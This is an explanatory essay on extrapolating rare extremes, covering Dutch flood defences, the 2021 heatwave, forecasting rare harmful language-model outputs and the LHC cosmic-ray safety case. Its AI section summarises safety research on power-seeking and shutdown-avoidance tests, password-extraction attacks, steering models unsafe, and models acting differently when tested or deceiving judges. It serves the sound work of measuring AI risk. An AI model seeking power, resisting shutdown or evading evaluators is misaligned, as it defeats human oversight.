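Within three weeks of the 1953 flood, the government had appointed a committee, mostly of engineers. The final report of the Delta Committee (1962) starts with how high the water could physically have risen. When the tide peaked on the morning of the flood, the storm was adding 3.04 m to it, but a few hours earlier it had been adding 3.30 m. Two weeks earlier, the tide itself could have been 0.44 m higher. With worse timing, the same storm could therefore have raised the water about 0.7 m further, and a stronger storm was possible. The committee found no absolute maximum. It chose to study a level of five metres above the datum, 1.15 m higher than the water reached in 1953.

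It then asked how often the sea would rise that high. Between 1859 and 1958 the water at Hook of Holland had passed 2.91 m seven times, 3 m twice and 3.28 m once. On a graph with a logarithmic scale for frequency, the commoner floods lay close to a straight line. Van Dantzig gives one such line, fitted to storms that had followed similar paths:

*h* = 2.03 − 0.75 log₁₀ *p*

Here *p* is the chance that the sea will rise above *h* metres in a given year. This chance falls tenfold with each extra 75 cm of height and is one in 10,000 at 5.03 m.

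The committee adopted a frequency of one in 10,000 a year for a five-metre flood, although it also drew other plausible curves above and below its "working-line". Its mathematical advisers called five metres "not entirely unacceptable" as an estimate of the 10,000-year level, but thought it was on the low side. The committee put the frequency of the 1953 flood at about one in 300 a year, so dikes built to the new level would be about 30 times safer.

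Van Dantzig approached the problem through costs. Raising a dike by *X* metres costs money but reduces the expected damage. In his simplest version, each metre costs *k*, the yearly chance of a flood is now *p*₀, a flood destroys property worth *V*, and the interest rate is *r*. If the chance of a flood falls with height as e^(−α*X*), the total cost is

fixed cost + *kX* + *p*₀*V*e^(−α*X*)/*r*

The total is lowest when one more centimetre of dike costs as much as it saves, which gives

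*X* = (1/α) ln(α*p*₀*V*/(*rk*))

Because of the logarithm, large errors in the inputs have only a modest effect. On the line above, α is about 3 per metre, so doubling the estimated property value adds only 23 cm to the dike. Using pessimistic values for everything and allowing for economic growth and sinking land, van Dantzig got 6.73 m, and he considered six metres reasonable. The committee kept five metres for central Holland because van Dantzig had assumed that any water above the chosen height would cause a total loss, whereas a sound dike can survive a little more than its design level. For the less populous south-west, the committee accepted a chance of about one in 4,000 a year.

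These calculations all assume that the straight line continues far beyond the record. The committee had about 100 years of data and needed to estimate a 10,000-year flood.

### The two theorems

Mathematicians have shown that extremes of many different kinds follow a few common patterns. In *Fighting the arch–enemy with mathematics*, De Haan (1990) recounts the theoretical and applied work done to find a safe height for the Dutch dikes.

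One theorem concerns the largest value in a block of measurements, such as the highest tide of each year. Take *n* independent measurements from the same distribution and call the largest *M*ₙ. Suppose that, after suitable shifting and rescaling, the distribution of *M*ₙ settles towards a fixed form as *n* grows, and that this form is not just a single value. It must then be a generalised extreme value distribution:

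P(*M*ₙ ≤ *x*) ≈ exp{−[1 + ξ(*x* − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

The location μ shifts the distribution up or down, the scale σ stretches it, and the shape ξ determines how quickly very large values become rare. *Forecasting extreme outcomes* compares the result to the central limit theorem, which explains why averages of many measurements tend to follow a bell curve. In both cases an analyst does not need to know the distribution of the individual measurements.

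Yearly maxima leave out the second-highest flood of a stormy year, even if it was higher than anything in the next ten years. The other theorem uses every measurement *X* above a high threshold *u*. Under the same conditions, as *u* rises, the amount by which measurements exceed it approaches a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(*X* − *u* > *y*, given *X* > *u*) ≈ (1 + ξ*y*/σᵤ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σᵤ depends on the threshold, but ξ is the same as in the first formula. When ξ is zero, the right-hand side becomes e^(−*y*/σᵤ), which is the committee's straight line.

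If ξ is negative, the distribution has an upper limit at *u* − σᵤ/ξ. If ξ is zero, it has no limit, and each tenfold drop in frequency adds the same height. If ξ is positive, each tenfold drop adds more height than the one before. Paciorek and Cooley (2025), in *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles*, note that analysts often find a positive ξ for rainfall and a negative one for temperature. For North Sea storm surges, de Valk and van den Brink (2025), in *An appraisal of the value of simulated weather data*, argue that ξ should be close to zero because a surge is roughly proportional to the square of the wind speed, for which there is good evidence of a ξ of zero.

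### What a small change in ξ does

Suppose the sea passes a threshold once a year on average, and the scale is 0.3 m, close to the value implied by van Dantzig's line. The height above the threshold that the sea passes once in *T* years is

*y* = (σᵤ/ξ)(*T*^ξ − 1)

or σᵤ ln *T* if ξ is zero.

| Frequency | ξ = −0.1 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | 0.6 m | 0.7 m | 0.8 m |
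| Once in 100 years | 1.1 m | 1.4 m | 1.8 m |
| Once in 10,000 years | 1.8 m | 2.8 m | 4.5 m |

At ten years the three columns differ by no more than about 20 cm, but at 10,000 years the highest figure is two and a half times the lowest. If ξ is −0.1, the sea can never rise more than 3 m above the threshold.

These cases are hard to distinguish with a century of records, because they differ most in the rarest floods, and 100 years contain only one 100-year flood on average. With *n* floods above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√*n*, or 0.1 for 100 floods if the true value is zero. Estimates from −0.2 to 0.2 would then be unsurprising. With the scale fixed at 0.3 m, the 10,000-year level is 1.3 m above the threshold if ξ is −0.2 and 8.0 m above it if ξ is 0.2. Narrowing the range for ξ to ±0.05 would take about 1,500 years of records.

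*Extreme winds and sea-surges in climate models* (van den Brink, 2005) describes a simulation of 5,336 years of surges at Delfzijl, a port in the north-east. Van den Brink divided the results into 46 records of 116 years each, about as long as the real one. Estimates of the 10,000-year surge from these records ranged from 4.5 to 17 m, although they all came from the same simulated climate. The full run gave 8.5 m and a ξ of about 0.09, but in 70% of the short records a standard test could not rule out a ξ of zero. The climate model was too coarse for its 8.5 m to be a reliable forecast for the real Delfzijl. Still, the spread between records suggests that an estimate based on any single century could be far off by chance.

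For many years the Dutch designed and tested their coastal defences using an analysis from 1993. De Valk and van den Brink report that its 95% range for the 10,000-year water level at Hook of Holland was 3.1 to 6.9 m. The lower end of that range is below the level the water reached in 1953.

### How extreme the data must be

Both theorems describe a limit, and a threshold used in practice may be too low for the formula to hold. A higher threshold reduces the resulting error but leaves fewer data points.

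Paciorek and Cooley tested this trade-off on 10,560 years of US weather, simulated by a machine-learning model. The long run let them compare the formulas' estimates with a direct count of extreme days. For rainfall, the usual fit to yearly maxima greatly overestimated the 1,000-year and 10,000-year amounts, especially in the wettest places. A fit to only the 500 or so wettest days at each location agreed well with the count. The check is stronger at 1,000 years, where the count is based on about ten events, than at 10,000 years, where it is based on one. Both fits worked for temperature.

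Those 500 days average one every 21 years. In a real record of 100 years, a threshold that high would leave about five days, far too few to estimate ξ. The study supports the mathematics when data are plentiful, but it cannot show that the simulated storms resemble real ones.

### Rising seas and unfamiliar storms

The theorems also assume that the measurements all come from the same distribution. The Dutch coast has never fully met this condition, because the land is sinking and the sea is rising. Van Dantzig allowed for dikes to sink by 0.7 m per century relative to the water. DutchNews.nl (2021) reported a projection by the Dutch meteorological institute that the sea could rise 1.2 m by about 2100 without an overall cut in greenhouse gas emissions, or possibly 2 m if Antarctic ice melted faster than forecast. On van Dantzig's line, a rise of 1.2 m makes any given flood level 40 times as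 frequent, so a level that the sea now passes once in 10,000 years would be passed once in 250 years.

Engineers can correct for a steady rise in sea level by removing the trend from old measurements and adding the projected rise to the design level. Changes in storms are harder to correct for. When van den Brink roughly doubled the carbon dioxide in his climate model, the 10,000-year surge at Delfzijl rose from 8.5 to 9.1 m, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

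In his warmer simulation, winds with a return period of more than 250 years were stronger than the fit to milder winds predicted, which suggested that a second kind of storm produced them. Van Dantzig had suspected something similar in the real record, because the highest floods tended to lie above his straight line.

An invented example shows why a second kind of storm matters. In the case with a ξ of zero, ordinary storms raise the water 3 m above the threshold about once in 22,000 years. If another kind of storm strikes once in 250 years, and one in ten of those raises the water that far, the combined frequency is about once in 2,200 years. There is a 67% chance that a century of records contains no storm of the second kind, and analysts could not infer its existence from the ordinary floods.

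De Valk and van den Brink think this is not a problem for the present Dutch coast. The storms that threaten it are winter cyclones, which vary continuously in strength, and long simulations show no kink in the frequency curve for extreme winds. De Valk and van den Brink accept that a warmer climate could bring a new kind of storm, such as the remains of tropical hurricanes.

### The 2021 heatwave in North America

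In late June 2021 a heatwave struck the Pacific coast of the United States and Canada, and an estimated 619 people died of the heat in British Columbia alone. *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2022) averaged daily maximum temperatures over a region that includes Seattle, Portland and Vancouver. The average reached 39.7°C, well above the previous record of 34.0°C.

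A generalised extreme value distribution fitted to the yearly maximum temperatures up to 2020, with an allowance for global warming, described those years very well. Its shape parameter ξ was about −0.4, which put the highest possible temperature at 35.5 ± 1.3°C. The heatwave exceeded that estimated maximum by more than 4°C.

Philip and colleagues tried to fix this in two ways. When they excluded the 2021 temperature from the data but rejected any distribution that made it impossible, ξ rose to about −0.2 and the heatwave's estimated return period was at least 10,000 years. When they included 2021 as an ordinary data point, the estimate fell to roughly 1,000 years, with a lower limit of 100 years. The estimated return period therefore differed at least tenfold depending on how they treated one summer. They were not fully satisfied with any of the three fits.

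One defence of the theory is that researchers studied this heatwave because it was so extreme. Philip and colleagues estimate that the world's land has room for about 60 heatwaves of this size, so a 1,000-year heatwave should strike somewhere about every 15 years. One record is therefore not astonishing. But this does not justify the original fit, which gave the event a probability of zero, because the probability would still be zero across all 60 areas.

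They could not tell whether the heatwave was very bad luck or involved a process missing from earlier heatwaves. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) describes familiar conditions at exceptional strength, including record temperatures in the middle of the atmosphere. Weather forecasters had predicted the extreme temperatures several days ahead by calculating how the atmosphere would develop from its state at the time.

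Better use of the same records may help. In *Explaining the unexplainable*, Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023) analysed 438 weather stations together instead of one at a time, and allowed for drought and greenhouse gases. Using only data up to 2020, they estimated upper limits on temperature that were above the 2021 temperatures at more than 96% of stations. However, they designed the model after the event, and even when the estimated limit is high enough to allow a temperature, the estimated probability of reaching that temperature may be badly wrong.

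Another response is to remove the hard limit. *Extending the blended generalized extreme value distribution* (2024) proposes a version of the distribution that has no such limit when ξ is negative, and finds that it forecasts extremes of heat and sea level better. *Statistics of Temperature Extremes and Implications for Electrical Power Infrastructure* (2026), a study of France, still uses the fitted limit to indicate the worst case. The 2021 heatwave is a strong reason not to design anything as if such a limit were real.

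### Simulated storms, margins and flood risk

Dutch researchers now supplement the tide records with physical models of the atmosphere and the sea. De Valk and van den Brink used more than 8,000 years of simulated weather from old seasonal forecasts. Each forecast runs for seven months, and after the first month its storms are practically independent of those in other forecasts, so together the forecasts provide a large sample of storms that could have happened. A second model calculates how high each storm would raise the water along the coast.

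The researchers took only ξ from the simulations and estimated the location and scale from real tide gauges. If a model makes every surge 10% too low, its ξ is still right even though its scale is wrong. This combination reduced the uncertainty in the ten-million-year water level by a factor of 2.4 on average. The larger sample alone could have reduced it by a factor of more than seven, but the models also have errors. The size of those errors is a rough guess, based partly on comparing two weather models that may share faults. The surge models also underestimate extreme water levels in the shallow Wadden Sea, and nobody has yet established why.

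In the new analysis, the 1953 water level at Hook of Holland has an annual probability of about 1 in 900, a third of the committee's estimate. At that rate, the chance of reaching that level at least once in the 132-year record is 14%, so the flood was unlikely but not extraordinary. Earlier estimates were higher partly because the 1953 flood had pulled up the fitted curve.

Safety margins protect against some of the remaining error. The Delta Committee required a dike to be completely safe at its design level, which leaves a reserve if the water rises slightly higher. It also had builders allow for waves, gusts and sinking ground. On van Dantzig's line, an extra metre of height makes a flood over the top about 20 times rarer. But in the worked example, a ξ of 0.1 instead of zero raises the 10,000-year level by 1.8 m, which is more than an extra metre would cover.

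The old standards concerned how often the sea would exceed a given level. But a dike can also fail at a lower level, for instance if water seeps underneath and washes out the soil. According to the Expertise Network for Flood Protection, the standards have limited the probability of flooding itself since January 2017. It says they also take the consequences into account, on the principle that everyone should have the same basic protection. The maximum allowed probability of coastal flooding now ranges from once in 5,000 years to once in a million years, depending on the place.

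These standards are closer to what people care about, but they require a longer extrapolation. Waves can cause a flood when the water is fairly low, and the calculation must also allow for uncertainty, so engineers need water levels for return periods of ten million years or more. The committee used 100 years of records to estimate the 10,000-year water level, and its successors have at most 140 years of measurements for their much longer extrapolation.

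## Rare harmful outputs of language models forecast from small tests

Before releasing a language model, developers usually test it on hundreds or thousands of inputs, but users then send it billions. If none of 1,000 test inputs produces a harmful answer, the zero-failure bound still allows about three million harmful answers to the next billion inputs.

Dutch engineers had a century of tide records and needed to estimate a 10,000-year flood, so they extrapolated from the highest tides. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) took the same approach in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolating from the riskiest test inputs to forecast rare harmful outputs.

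### Near-failures in a clean test

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same input can produce a refusal on one occasion and a harmful answer on another. Each input therefore has a query risk, the probability that it makes the model produce an unwanted output. Testers normally record each answer only as harmful or harmless, so two inputs that both led to a refusal look the same in the results, even if their query risks are one in 100 and one in a trillion.

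Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that checking a single answer per request can miss much of a model's harmful behavior. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the models' safety training. For each request, they first generated one answer by always choosing the most likely next word, then sampled 10,000 answers at random. The table gives the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer.

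| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another AI model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes matter more as the failures get rarer. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if the tested model never gave a harmful one. The judge must have made this mistake less often on Olmo's answers, but some of the rare failures in the other rows may still be false alarms.

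Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute and cannot measure a risk of one in a trillion, so for most of their experiments Jones and colleagues calculated probabilities directly. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of a sentence's words gives the chance that the model will write exactly that sentence. For each topic, they chose one sentence containing dangerous information and calculated its probability after each input. Each calculation takes a single pass through the model, but it understates the risk because the model can give the same information in many other words.

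### A line through the ten highest scores

The forecast starts by turning each query risk *p* into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

The score rises with the risk but has no upper limit. A straight line through the probabilities themselves would soon pass 1, which is impossible for a probability.

The testers then rank the scores. With *m* test inputs, they assume that a share *i*/(*m* + 1) of all inputs would score above the *i*-th highest. They fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of this share, *S*:

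ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*

The worst of *n* future inputs should be close to the score that one input in *n* exceeds. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives

ψ = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

and reversing the transformation turns this score back into a query risk, *p* = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

In an invented example, a test has 1,000 inputs, and the line through the ten highest scores runs from a query risk of one in a trillion to one in a million.

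| Number of inputs | Query risk of the worst one | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻¹² | Test |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | Test |
| 10,000 | 10⁻³ | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁵, or 1 in 32 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 10⁻⁰·⁷⁵, or about 1 in 6 | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of inputs halves the exponent. Testers who took one answer from each of the 1,000 inputs would almost certainly see no harmful answers, but the worst of a million inputs would produce a harmful answer about one time in six.

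Using the line means assuming that the scores have a shape parameter of zero, as the Delta Committee assumed for the sea. Jones and colleagues had only a loose theoretical reason for this, which was that drawing more inputs resembles training a model for longer, and longer training reduces a model's errors along a similar curve. They suggested that later work check whether another shape fits better.

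A harmful answer can be likely across many inputs even when no single input is likely to produce one. If each of a million inputs has a query risk of one in a million, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore used the extrapolated line to forecast this total risk as well as the risk from the worst input.

### Accuracy up to a thousandfold

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about ten chemicals and nine biological topics. An AI model without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 requests for each. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecasts with the actual highest risk.

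Of the forecasts that extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the actual figure, compared with 72% across all settings. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. In absolute probability, the average error was below 0.02, so many of those misses probably concerned risks so small that the error hardly matters.

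The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. This advantage is useful because a forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The researchers also tested for three kinds of misaligned action: seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own data elsewhere. They varied the instructions that set up a model for a particular job, and asked it multiple-choice questions. In one example from *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Anthropic's summary of the research, a model chooses between creating new policies, which would increase its influence, and analysing existing ones.

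The summary reports an average error of 0.05 in the forecast probability, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18, when no test input made the model more likely than not to choose the bad answer. Developers most need a forecast in those cases. Jones and colleagues warn that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open-ended use.

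The experiments extrapolated at most about a thousandfold, but going from 1,000 test inputs to a billion uses is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expected the method to work at that scale because the line extends only a little further on a logarithmic graph. However, a billion uses also include kinds of input far too rare to appear in the test.

### Failure types missing from the test

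Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that chance is one source of the forecast's errors. With ten scores, it makes the forecast too high on average. The method treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as a score that one input in 1,001 would exceed. The score's true rarity varies from test to test, but on a logarithmic scale it is, on average, rarer than that. The method therefore makes high scores look too common, and the line rises too steeply. Even if the true scores follow a straight line, a forecast for 100 times the test size is, on average, about right for 460 times the test size.

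The forecast can also be wrong because of the curve's shape. It is too high if high scores become rare faster than the line implies, and too low if they become rare more slowly.

A more dangerous error arises when real use contains a type of failure that the test lacks. Suppose one input in 100,000 belongs to such a type. The chance that a test of 10,000 inputs includes none of them is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 90%

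Suppose a small test misses a type of input that makes up one in 100,000 uses and causes harm half the time. Ten million uses would include about 100 of these inputs, and the model would produce about 50 harmful outputs in response. A line fitted to the tested inputs might put the riskiest query's chance of causing harm at only one in 10,000. A test would need about 300,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of including the missing type even once.

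A better way of fitting the line would not help here, because ordinary inputs may contain no information about the rare type of input. Flood engineers have the same problem when a second kind of storm has not struck since their records began.

Comparing the test inputs with real ones may not reveal the gap either. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two collections of inputs can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have worst cases arbitrarily far apart. In their proof, the collections differ only in a dangerous type of input that makes up two of every *n* inputs, where *n* is the number of uses. When *n* is ten million, these inputs barely change any average but still determine the worst case.

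Schwarzer and Niekum also found that forecasts were too low on real data. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots, and scored each by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In one case, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 others, only about eight times as many, was about 60 times too low.

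The shape of the tail also varied greatly with the kind of score. Forecasts for WildChat conversations scored by the length or toxicity of the reply tended to be too high, probably because such scores level off near an upper limit. A developer therefore cannot correct every forecast by multiplying it by the same safety factor.

### Training a model to be predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make the forecast more accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large pool of inputs at random into a small test set and a large set that stands in for real use. They use the small set to forecast the highest scores in the large one, measure how far off the forecast is, and adjust the model to reduce the error.

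A model can also become more predictable by getting worse. In one run without a safeguard, the forecasts improved greatly, but the highest chance of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The researchers therefore normally allow only changes that would lower an input's risk score.

One experiment tested this on a small model that had to keep a password secret. Most inputs were moderately strong attempts to extract it, and about one in 300 was a much stronger attack. A test set of 44 inputs usually contained none of the strong attacks, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. The training reduced the typical forecast error from about 1.8 orders of magnitude to about 0.2. Ordinary safety training, which only lowers the risk scores, reduced the highest risk by a similar amount but improved the forecast much less.

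The results on real prompts were more modest. In the first attempts with the toxic prompts, training ruined the model's replies. Gentler training left the replies normal and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts the model had not trained on, reducing the squared error by a factor of about three.

The largest model Schwarzer and Niekum trained had eight billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest commercial models. The method also needs examples of the rare failures during training, so it has not been shown to help with types of failure that nobody has anticipated. A model may also learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for instance by revealing the password later in its reply. They checked 8,064 longer replies for this and found no leaks, but other scores would need their own checks.

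### Estimating rare outputs without waiting for them

Developers can instead search for inputs that make a model fail. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) explains that such a search can find extreme failures but does not measure how probable they are in use. OpenAI simulates ordinary use, which gives a probability but is too imprecise for very rare events. Several groups have therefore borrowed methods that other sciences use to estimate the probability of rare events from a manageable number of samples.

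Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, which draws samples from a source where the event is common and then corrects for having done so. They made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, which made it less likely to refuse. They drew *k* answers from the unsafe version and estimated the original model's query risk as

(1/*k*) × Σ (original model's probability of the answer)/(unsafe version's probability of the answer)

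where the sum covers only the harmful answers. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer half the time, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. The estimated query risk is then 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. With 500 samples, the unsafe version supplies about 250 harmful answers to work with. The original model would have a 95% chance of supplying none.

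The estimates agreed with direct counts while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the direct counts came from 10,000 answers per request, so they could not confirm risks much below one in 10,000, and the comparison left out requests with a count of zero. Some of the published estimates are far smaller, down to a few in a trillion, and nobody has checked those by counting. An estimate can also be much too low if the original model can fail in a way that the unsafe version rarely does.

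Small changes in wording altered the risk enormously. Angell and colleagues had an AI model rewrite each request in 25 ways with much the same meaning. For one question about demeaning someone because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated query risk rose from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 in the worst rewrite. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk of the topic as a whole.

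To cover many wordings, the researchers combined the estimates with extreme value theory. Using 30% of about 7,700 rewritten requests, they accurately predicted how likely the worst risk among the remaining 70% was to exceed various levels. This was a fairly easy test, because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first and a random split would put rewrites of the same question in both.

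Pernice and Aranguri also use an unsafe version of the model in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*. They blend it with the original in different proportions, measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, and extend the trend to the original. The logarithm of the compliance rate fell in a nearly straight line as the original's share increased. On one small model, the method distinguished requests that would eventually succeed from those that would not about as well as direct sampling with up to 30 times as many answers, and it beat importance sampling. The forecast depends on the line staying straight beyond the measured blends, and the researchers accept that it may not in other settings.

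An unsafe version of a model can itself be dangerous if the failures are severe. Liu, Didier and colleagues avoid making one in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) by sampling from the original model and periodically shifting effort towards the partly written answers that seem most likely to end in the rare event. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling on safety-related tasks with both small and large models.

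The method that reaches the rarest outputs comes from statistical physics. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, describes how it starts with a finished answer, cuts it at some point and has the model write a new ending. A rule then accepts or rejects the new version, favouring rarer answers. The researchers repeat this with weaker and stronger preferences for rarity, then combine the results mathematically to cancel the preference. According to the conference's summary of the paper, the eight million generated answers included some with an estimated frequency of one in 100 trillion.

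That experiment used a tiny model trained on children's stories and measured how hard the text was to read, which a formula can rate instantly and consistently. A judge of harmfulness is slower and makes mistakes. If only one output in 100 trillion is a real failure, almost any error rate would produce far more mistakes than real failures.

All of these methods need harmful outputs to appear somewhere, if only in an unsafe version of the model. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the risk without finding any bad inputs. Suppose an AI system's action counts as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all strongly active, and each is strongly active for one input in 100. If the features are independent, the chance that all 20 are strongly active at once is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Researchers could estimate this chance by measuring how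 often each feature is strongly active on harmless inputs, without ever seeing a catastrophe.

This is the same multiplication as at a fault tree's AND gate, and a common cause can make the result wrong in the same way. If a single kind of request activates all 20 features, the true probability is the frequency of that request. The centre proposes following the whole pattern of activity through the network, layer by layer, and one version tracks which features tend to be active together. In the centre's experiments, however, this approach had not yet done better than importance sampling.

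### From a harmful output to a catastrophe

These methods estimate how often a model produces a certain kind of output. To use them to estimate the risk of a catastrophe, a developer has to make several further assumptions.

Forecasts from a sample of inputs assume that users will keep sending the same mixture, but attackers look for inputs that work. If a request has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful output each time, someone who sends it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers can also try new wordings and share the ones that succeed, so a type of input that was one in 100 million could become common within days. Jones and colleagues left the study of attackers who adapt to the model for later research.

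The Alignment Research Center suggests treating the testers' search as the source of inputs and estimating the chance that it will ever find a catastrophic one, even if it has found none so far. The resulting probability applies to a specified attacker and may be far too low for users who search harder than the testers did.

Angell and colleagues studied single replies from models that do not reason before answering, but models now also carry out long tasks. If each step of a task had an independent one in 10,000 chance of a harmful action, a task of 1,000 steps would have a 9.5% chance of at least one. Real steps are not independent, because an early mistake or a bad plan affects later steps. Angell and colleagues give a formula that extends importance sampling to long conversations by multiplying together the corrections for each turn. The product can vary so widely that a few samples determine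 the estimate. The formula also needs a realistic simulation of the user and, for an agent on the internet, of the websites and people it deals with.

A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test, so its test scores could lie on a straight line that does not apply to real use. The Alignment Research Center argues that rare test outputs may still reveal a model that only pretends to be safe, because such a model will occasionally mistake a test for real use. Its chance of deliberately causing harm in testing might be tiny, but still far higher than a safe model's chance of doing so by accident. Finding the difference requires a detector that can recognise a catastrophic action, and the centre says it does not yet know how to build one. Angell and colleagues similarly note that a capable misaligned model might deceive their judge.

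An output correctly identified as harmful may still do no harm. Jones and colleagues mostly measured whether a model would write a particular sentence. That sentence might be freely available elsewhere, and its reader might be a student, or a criminal who lacks the materials and skill to use it. To estimate the expected number of deaths from 50 harmful outputs, an analyst also needs the probabilities that someone will misuse them and that defences will fail. In the models of AI-assisted attacks, these probabilities are based largely on expert judgement.

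The language model forecasts also differ from flood forecasts because they extrapolate the probability of an output whose severity stays the same. A flood record measures height, and higher floods do more damage, so extrapolating the record can estimate the chance of a disastrous flood. An input that is certain to produce an insult gets the highest possible score in the language model forecasts, but it is no closer to causing a catastrophe than an input that produces the same insult once in a million attempts.

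## The Large Hadron Collider and the argument from cosmic rays

The methods described so far all start from a lesser event, such as a failed pump, a near-accident, a high tide or an unwanted output. Physicists had no such event to study when they had to judge whether the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) might destroy the Earth, because no collider had ever come close to doing so. The LHC, at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, accelerates two beams of protons almost to the speed of light and collides them head-on.

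Critics feared three disasters. The collisions might create a microscopic black hole that would sink into the Earth and swallow it. They might create a strangelet, a clump of hypothetical matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. Or they might trigger vacuum decay, in which empty space drops to a lower energy state and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches.

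### Collisions that nature has already made

Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, based CERN's safety case largely on cosmic rays, fast particles from space that constantly strike the Earth and other bodies. The argument has four premises:

1. Cosmic rays have long produced collisions at least as energetic as the LHC's, in far greater numbers.
2. If LHC collisions could create something dangerous, cosmic rays would have created it too.
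3. It would then have destroyed the Earth or many stars.
4. The Earth and the stars are still here.

If all four are true, the LHC is safe.

When a cosmic ray hits a stationary proton, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward, so it needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match a head-on collision in the LHC. That is about 14,000 times the energy of a proton in the LHC's beams, but physicists have observed cosmic rays of about 10²⁰ electronvolts. About 250,000 cosmic rays above the required energy strike the Earth every second, and more than 3 × 10²² have struck it since it formed. CERN expected about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of the LHC's two main detectors over the life of the experiments. Cosmic rays have therefore already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth alone.

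If each programme counts as one trial, the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence follows directly.

| Where the cosmic rays struck | Equivalent LHC programmes | Zero-failure bound per programme |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth | 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
| The Sun | 1 billion | 1 in 330 million |
| All stars in the visible universe | 10³¹ | 1 in 3 × 10³⁰ |

The last bound is too low, because nobody would notice one missing star among 10²². If astronomers would notice only after one star in 1,000 had vanished, the bound would be about one in a trillion. The LHC started in late 2009 and no disaster followed, but by this count its whole programme adds only one trial to the 100,000 already provided by cosmic rays hitting the Earth.

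### Slow black holes and dense stars

The comparison with cosmic rays does not account for a difference in speed. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would keep most of the ray's momentum and cross the Earth in a fraction of a second. In the LHC, two protons collide with equal and opposite momentum, so a black hole could emerge slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. The Earth might therefore be vulnerable to a slow black hole even if it has survived billions of fast ones.

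Most physicists expected the LHC to produce no black holes. Ordinary gravity is far too weak to make them at its energies, so they could form only if space has extra dimensions that strengthen gravity at very short distances. Even then, theory predicts that they would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation. Because nobody had observed this directly, Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, assumed that the prediction was wrong and examined what a stable black hole would do.

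Any black hole produced at the LHC would usually be electrically charged, because it would form from colliding quarks, the charged particles inside protons. Matter slows charged objects in a well-understood way. The Earth can stop charged black holes of up to about half the greatest mass that the LHC could produce, and the Sun can stop the rest. If such black holes can form, cosmic rays would have been producing them inside the Earth and the Sun for billions of years. Both have survived, so charged black holes from the LHC must be harmless.

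A neutral black hole would pass through both the Earth and the Sun. But to be neutral and stable, it would have to lose its charge through a quantum process very similar to the one that makes black holes evaporate. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which a black hole could lose its charge without evaporating, but they also assumed that this could happen.

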